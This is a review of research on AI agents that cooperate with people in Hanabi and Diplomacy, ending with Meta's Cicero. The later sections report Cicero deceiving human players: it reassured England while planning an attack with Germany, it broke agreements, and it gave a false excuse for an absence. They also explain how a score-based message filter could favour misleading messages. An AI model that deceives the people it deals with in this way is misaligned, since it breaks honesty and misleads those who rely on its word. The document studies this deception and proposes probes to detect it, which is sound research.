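*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a Hanabi agent trained by reinforcement learning with a clone of the author as its partner. The author built the clone by modelling his own decisions in the game. According to the paper, the agent began by imitating human play and then found variations that scored higher with the clone. This resembles the cloned partner in Overcooked, except that the data came from one person. An agent trained this way might learn that person's habits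 as well as those that people generally share, so the important test is how well it plays with other people.

Agents based on human data have outscored experts at playing Hanabi with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two such agents. One learned a best response to a model that imitated human players, and the other, piKL3, used search and learning that stayed close to human play. A varied group of people played with these agents and with experts who had each spent more than 500 hours on Hanabi. Random usernames and artificial delays made it hard to tell which partners were agents.

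Both agents scored higher than the experts overall, mainly because they did better with non-experts. Experts clearly outscored the agents when paired with other experts, probably because they shared more conventions. Each group had few games, and many advanced players rarely play the standard two-player game with strangers. Even so, a single average for "human partners" hides a large difference between beginners and experts.

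The standard for human-level play also depends on which people are measured. The 2021 paper on human decision models reports that pairs on the website Hanab.live average 17 points. But the 1,858 two-player games from the same site released with *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) average 23.37, and none scored below 13. All of these players follow a collection of written conventions, which they combine in different ways.

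The challenge uses this community's games to create standard test partners. Dizdarević and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the moves in more than 100,000 two-player games, and another on about 46,500 three-player games. Imitation alone works poorly in situations that the recordings don't cover, so they continued training in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy:

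$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\big).$$

The first term trains the new policy, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$, to score well, and the second penalizes it when its action probabilities move away from the clone's. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, self-play could replace the human conventions with new ones.

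Entrants may use only 3,079 human games, about 2% of the full data. They register their experiment in advance and play 1,000 games with the human proxies through an online service, which stops them from training on the test partners. An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts people's moves in games it has not seen.

The baselines include off-belief learning, best response to a clone, Fictitious Co-Play and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods still have considerable difficulty with human-compatible play. The proxies make results repeatable, but they represent skilled players who share a set of conventions, so an agent could learn those conventions well and still confuse a beginner.

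### Adapting to a partner

Most of these agents avoid the need to adapt. Before the game, Other-Play and off-belief learning choose a strategy that should suit any partner trained in the same way. A best response to a clone relies on the partner resembling the people in the recordings. Rainbow could not adapt to a partner's habits because it remembers only one action.

The Other-Play and off-belief agents could use their memory to work out which conventions a partner follows. They have little reason to learn this, because their training doesn't include partners with clearly different conventions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in the off-belief paper that people often adapt to each other and introduce new conventions during a game, and that their method doesn't capture this.

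James Goodman's agent, which won the 2018 Hanabi competition, did try to identify its partners. According to Bard and colleagues, it used Bayes' rule to estimate which of several known policies the other players were following, and simulated their next moves with those policies. The corridor agent takes the same approach and has the same weakness. The approach worked fairly well in the competition, where many bots used published rules, but Bard and colleagues doubt the result would extend to partners built in other ways.

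People may have done much of the adapting in the experiments with human partners. Siu and colleagues found that scores were significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first, and they attribute the improvement to learning by the human players. An agent with a simple, fixed strategy could benefit from this if people find its behaviour easy to learn, so a high score with people doesn't show that the agent has modelled them.

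Bard and colleagues proposed a test that would let an agent adapt to a new partner. Before each game, the agent would watch ten games that the partner had played with copies of itself. Their own agents could not use these games. With an agent that can, an experimenter could sometimes show ten games by a different partner instead. If the agent's score stayed the same, it would not be using the games to model its current partner.

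## Diplomacy: predicting people who negotiate

Hanabi players share a goal, but in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, they have to find their own partners and can abandon them at any time. They talk in private before each move, and their promises aren't binding. An agent that plays with people therefore has to predict what they will do, partly from what they say.

### How the game works

Each player commands the armies and fleets of one power, such as France or Turkey, on a map of Europe. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres. Holding more centres lets a player build more units, and a player with 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, players secretly write an order for every unit, then reveal all orders at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region, carry an army across water or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player.

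*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that all units are equally strong and there are no dice. A lone attack on a defended region therefore fails, while an attack with one supporter succeeds if the defender has none. The support has to match the attack exactly. If France supports an English move into Belgium but England moves into Holland, the support is wasted. Players can make little progress without help, so they have to predict who will give it.

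Researchers often use a version without messages, called no-press Diplomacy, in which players can signal to each other only through their moves. In both versions, most games end without an outright winner. A common rule then gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, the share $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$ of the points. A player with ten centres, facing six players with four each, gets $100/196$, or 51%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, about 14.3%, which is the baseline for the scores below.

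### Strong with two players, out of step with seven

A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations on one turn. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to handle this many options by self-play, without human games, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). One network proposes sets of orders for every player, and another estimates how well each player will do after the turn. DORA looks for an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and both networks learn from the result. Because the first network may fail to propose good moves, DORA also varies the orders of a few neighbouring units in its best candidates and adds any variation that would earn more.

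In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a correction for luck. As in two-player poker, an exact equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponent, but DORA's strategy is only approximate. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat DORA, and it won about 90% of the time.

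In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. DipNet, introduced in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), imitates moves from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot uses networks trained on human games and searches one turn ahead. The "human-start" agent was trained by much the same method as DORA, but it began from networks trained on human games and kept their move proposals fixed during self-play. The table shows the single agent's average score as a percentage.

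| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-start | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

DORA scores above the 14.3% average among DipNets, which are weak players, but below it among SearchBots and almost nothing among human-start agents. The other agents do just as badly among six DORAs, so a general lack of skill can't explain both results. Even two DORAs trained from different random seeds scored only 7.5% and 3.2% when each joined six copies of the other.

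Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the game's many equilibria. Suppose two allies want to attack a neighbour. Either can attack while the other supports, and each arrangement is stable once both expect it. A player used to one arrangement who joins a group that uses the other will support attacks that never come. These arrangements are conventions, like the colour codes in Hanabi, and nothing in self-play steers agents toward the ones people use. The problem disappears in two-player games with opposed interests, because there is nobody to coordinate with.

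### piKL: habits and expected value

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) measured how closely such agents match human play by comparing each agent's most probable order for a unit with the order a person gave. DORA's order matched 29.1% of the time, and the human-start agent's order matched 37.8% of the time. A network trained to imitate people predicted their orders much better than either agent but played badly, while a search for an equilibrium played well but predicted poorly.

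Their method, piKL, assumes that a player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that the imitation network gives to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the action's expected value. The predicted policy $\pi$ is the one that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from human habits. At the maximum, $Q(a) - \lambda \ln\big(\pi(a)/\tau(a)\big)$ has the same value for every action, and rearranging gives

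$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 20% of the time and the second 80%, although the first is worth 1 and the second 0. With $\lambda = 10$, the first action's weight is $0.2\,e^{0.1} \approx 0.221$ and the second's is 0.8, so the first action's probability is 0.22. That probability rises to 0.40 with $\lambda = 1$ and to 0.97 with $\lambda = 0.2$. The two actions are equally likely at $\lambda = 1/\ln 4 \approx 0.72$.

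If people had no habits, $\tau$ would be the same for every action, and this would be the rule that the Bayesian planners used for agents in a maze, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. piKL replaces that uniform $\tau$ with a network's estimate of how likely people are to choose each action.

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on its size relative to the values, which in Diplomacy are roughly shares of the final score, between 0 and 1. If the less usual action in the example were worth five percentage points more, it would get a probability of 29% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 97% at $\lambda = 0.01$.

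The value of an order also depends on what the other six players do, so piKL applies the formula over many rounds, using up to 30 likely actions for each player. In each round, every simulated player applies the formula to the average value each of its actions has had so far. The policies, averaged over all rounds, are used to predict how people will play, and the agent can also draw its own move from them.

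In chess and Go, adding a search that stays close to human habits predicted human moves slightly more accurately than imitation alone. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for strong chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. A network that only imitates apparently misses some of people's planning. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL did not clearly predict people better than imitation did, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ it predicted them equally well and scored 1.4 times as much. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it beat the unrestricted searches in both score and accuracy.

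### Diplodocus and a population of player types

People differ in how closely they follow the usual moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the single $\lambda$ with a list of possible values, each representing a type of player. The higher a type's $\lambda$, the more it follows habit rather than pursuing its score. The paper's agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players may be any of these types and that they are equally uncertain about its type. It then plays as a type with a low $\lambda$.

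Unlike the corridor agent with its list of types, Diplodocus doesn't learn during play which type it faces. It gives all its listed values of $\lambda$ equal probability throughout the game, so even if Turkey has played strictly by habit for ten turns, Diplodocus does not become more confident that Turkey will continue to do so.

Diplodocus also uses this method during self-play, so its value network learns what positions are worth when the other players behave somewhat like people. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named after the lower of the two $\lambda$ values each used in training. They tested Diplodocus-High's network on about 630 held-out human games. It continued to predict moves accurately as its play improved, whereas DORA's predictions got worse as training went on.

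They then held a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. Two other agents, DORA and BRBot, also took part. BRBot learned a best response to a network that imitates people, much like the Overcooked player that trained with a human clone. The table gives average scores with standard errors, and ranks based on a rating that also accounts for the opponents' strength and the starting country.

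| Player | Rank among 43 | Average score (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27 ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 2 | 25 ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26 ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23 ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13 ± 3 | 50 |

The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, nearly three times its standard error of 5. Diplodocus-High's four-point lead over BRBot is smaller than its standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone doesn't show which of the two is stronger, or that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The difference was much clearer in games among artificial agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. The researchers suggest that BRBot learned to exploit blunders that the imitation network makes and people usually don't.

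DORA scored 13% in games with people, who are more varied than six copies of one program. That score is close to the 14.3% that an average player gets, and better than DORA's games with SearchBots and human-start agents would suggest. DORA was a mediocre partner and rival, although the same method had beaten top players in the two-player game.

### From a conversation to a move

Unlike these agents, which can't talk, Cicero negotiates in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta presented it in 2022 in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They trained it on 125,261 games played on the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of those games included messages, nearly 13 million in all.

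Suppose Cicero is playing France and has just proposed to England that they stop fighting. England replies. Cicero now goes through these steps:

1. A network trained on human games reads the board, the recent moves and the conversation between France and England. It predicts what people would do as France and as England in this situation.
2. piKL starts from these predictions and raises the probability of actions that would benefit the player taking them. The result is a prediction for England. Cicero does the same separately for each of the other five players.
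3. Other players may be coordinating in conversations that Cicero can't see. Cicero therefore samples 1,000 combinations of their moves and gives more weight to combinations that fit together.
4. Cicero picks the action that does best against these predictions, with a small penalty for actions that people in its position would rarely choose after the same conversation.
5. This action becomes Cicero's half of the "intent" for its next message to England. For England's half, Cicero looks at the moves England is fairly likely to make and picks the one that is best for Cicero.
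6. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message that fits the intent, and a series of filters rejects bad ones.

Cicero repeats this whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest intended action.

Bakhtin and colleagues compare three replies England could give in this situation. The board is the same each time, so the changes in Cicero's prediction come from the reply. When England agreed to disengage, Cicero predicted an English withdrawal 85% of the time and pulled its own fleet back. When England answered that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted an attack about 90% of the time and attacked first. When England agreed but asked France to leave two more regions, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

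Cicero uses piKL to weigh a promise against the gain from breaking it, and has no separate component that judges during play whether a message is a lie. The weight it gives the promise depends on $\lambda$, a number its designers chose. In a made-up example, England promises to withdraw, and the imitation network gives a 90% chance that it will withdraw and a 10% chance that it will attack, but attacking would earn England five points more. The predicted chance of an attack rises to 15% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 94% at $\lambda = 0.01$.

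Because the conversations are separate, Cicero can also account for what a player doesn't know. If Cicero and Germany secretly plan to attack England, England's move can't depend on that plan. Cicero predicts England's move using only its own conversation with England, so it predicts that England will act on a mistaken view of the situation. According to Meta AI, Cicero also predicts what the other players expect it to do. ToMnet had to learn which events an agent had missed, whereas Cicero's designers decided which messages go into each prediction.

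Cicero's model of another player is explicit, with one part learned and the other hand-built. Networks trained on games predict how people usually play and estimate the values of positions. People wrote the planning loop, including the assumption that players trade off habit against gain, the pairing of conversations and the formula that combines everything.

### Controlling what Cicero writes

To train the language model, Bakhtin and colleagues needed to label every message in the human games with an intent. The moves players made are unreliable labels, because a player may have lied or changed plans later. They therefore trained another network to predict moves, using only conversations in which a lie detector had found no deception. For each message, this network predicted what the two players would do if the conversation ended there. On a small test set, these labels matched the content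 of messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

Diplomacy experts rated messages in 126 situations. They found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a model that saw the board but not the intent. The filters catch some of the remaining errors. One drops messages that would make the intended actions seem less likely to the recipient. In a test on about 1,000 expert-labelled messages, it caught 65% of those it should have removed. Another drops messages that would lower Cicero's expected score.

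Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%. Cicero averaged 25.8%, which left its 82 human opponents with an average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which ranked players by their best three games.

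The league's players did not know they were playing with an agent until the research was over. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives two reasons. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known agent differently. In earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to find the agent so they could attack it.

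### How much did the talking help?

Cicero's high scores could come from conversation or from good moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) first tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, four copies played without messages, while the other three used ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The most helpful kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

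Copies of Cicero may gain little from talking because they already predict one another well from the board. The result doesn't show how much messages help with people, whose plans are harder to guess. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore organised 24 more games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. This time, the people knew Cicero was playing.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of these games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance. Supply centres are a better guide to the difference. Cicero ended with far more of them than people did as Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), but with about the same number as Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

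To study the conversations, Wongkamjan and colleagues had to match words to moves. They annotated 8,878 utterances from earlier games with a formal notation for meaning, then trained a program to translate new messages into it. From "I'll support you into Sweden", the program extracts an order for a particular unit, using the names of the sender and recipient. People entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and the researchers took Cicero's initial plans from its logged intents. This gave them three things to compare:

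- If a player agrees to an action and it is missing from that player's final orders, they count a broken commitment.
- If a player suggests an action to somebody who did not plan it, and it appears in that person's final orders, they count a successful persuasion.

Cicero and people each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. The table shows how often they succeeded and the percentage of messages with a broken commitment.

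| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments (%) | Successful persuasion attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5 | 21.1 |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Cicero to person | 0.76 | 10.9 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57 | 7.0 |

People persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero may have lacked skill, or players may have distrusted it. They were looking out for an agent and marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. The measure also counts a change of plan as persuasion even when something else caused it, such as a message from a third player.

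Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, but the evidence is less clear than it looks in the table. Only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. Cicero also writes nearly twice as many messages as a person, which lowers its rate of broken commitments per message. The program flagged about 1.4 broken commitments per player per game for people and 1.3 for Cicero.

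People also marked their own deliberate lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to other people. The paper reports these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, they are about 5.3% and 2.0%. People still lied more often to Cicero, but by a factor of less than three rather than six.

They were themselves poor at recognising lies. They suspected 162 of the messages between people of being lies, and only five of those were lies according to their senders. A random selection of 162 messages would have contained about three lies.

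### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero's makers write that they controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design gives some support to this claim, because the labels for the language model came from a network trained on apparently truthful conversations, and each message depends on the action Cicero plans to play that turn.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reject the claim after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, which doesn't require Cicero to have beliefs or goals. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there, and later told Germany that England believed it. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero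 planned the attack with Germany before reassuring England.

Cicero sometimes broke its agreements. In one game, it accepted a demilitarised zone with England, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another, it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. It also gave a false excuse for a ten-minute technical failure, telling a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

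The two accounts are partly about different things. Cicero's makers tried to make messages agree with its planned moves for the current turn. That leaves out several kinds of false statement:

- Cicero can change its plan after a message. The earlier message may have been accurate when it was sent, but the recipient still ends up deceived.
- Intents for later turns come from a network that imitates people, not from Cicero's planner, so a promise of lasting peace has little behind it.
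- An excuse for an absence isn't about moves at all, and an intent can't control it.

The North Sea case is harder to explain this way if the attack was due that same turn. One possible cause is a problem that Bakhtin and colleagues mention. When Cicero plans something hostile, its language model receives a kind of intent that is rare in its training data, because people seldom announce an attack to the victim. The filter for messages that contradict the intent should catch a false reassurance, but it misses about a third of the messages it should remove.

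The filter for expected score favours messages that lead the recipient to act in Cicero's interest, which is nearly how the supplement describes it. If a reassuring message makes England less likely to defend itself, this filter will let it through. Cicero could therefore send misleading messages more often than its language model alone would, even though nobody trained it to lie.

Park and colleagues chose striking examples and do not give a rate, so they don't show how often Cicero deceived people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* does give rates, but its program for finding broken commitments looks for specific moves and misses false promises of an alliance. The transcripts do show that Cicero sometimes deceived its allies. The claim that it was "largely honest" is harder to test, and depends on whether honesty covers only the next move or the whole relationship.

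### What Cicero's records show, and what would take a probe

Cicero models the other players explicitly, so researchers can read much of the model without any special method. They can log the predicted probability of every likely move by every player, the intended action behind each message and the filters' scores. They can then compare the predictions with the moves that people made. If the predictions are well calibrated, attacks that Cicero predicts with 90% probability should happen about 90% of the time.

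The intents could also help settle the argument about the North Sea. If Cicero's intended orders already included an attack when it reassured England, the message contradicted Cicero's plan. If not, Cicero changed its plan later, which looks more like a broken promise.

Other information may exist only in the networks' activations. Cicero's planner reasons about a conversation only in terms of the current turn, and its developers say that it doesn't model how its messages affect a relationship over a whole game. But its language model was trained on millions of messages, including ones between players who cooperated with or betrayed each other. The model's activations may distinguish a friendly player from one who is about to attack, or a sincere promise from a false one, even though no part of Cicero outputs this information. The networks in DORA and Diplodocus may similarly represent which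 players are working together, although they output only proposed orders and expected scores.

None of the Diplomacy studies described here reports probing a language model for such information. Wongkamjan and colleagues used the logged intents, which the planner produces and which don't show what the language model represents. Park and colleagues cite attempts to determine from a language model's activations whether it represents a sentence as true or false. A related method could test whether Cicero's language model represents another player's honesty.

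The 273 messages to Cicero that people marked as lies would be natural labels for training a probe. On players left out of its training, the probe would have to separate these lies from truthful messages better than a classifier that sees only the text and the board. With so few lies, from at most 69 players, it could detect only a fairly strong signal. If it found one, the next step would be to change that signal and see whether Cicero's replies became more guarded. Cicero's move predictions would probably not change, because a separate network makes them.

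Such tests matter more for agents without a separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software for testing any language model on the full game with negotiation, without the specialised components that Cicero needed. It also names two newer agents: Richelieu, which learns through self-play, and DipLLM, which needs only light additional training. A general language model that writes its own orders and messages may never write down what it expects each player to do. A researcher can ask it for these predictions, but its answers may differ from whatever determines its orders. A more direct test would be to change the activations that seem to encode a prediction and see whether the orders change.
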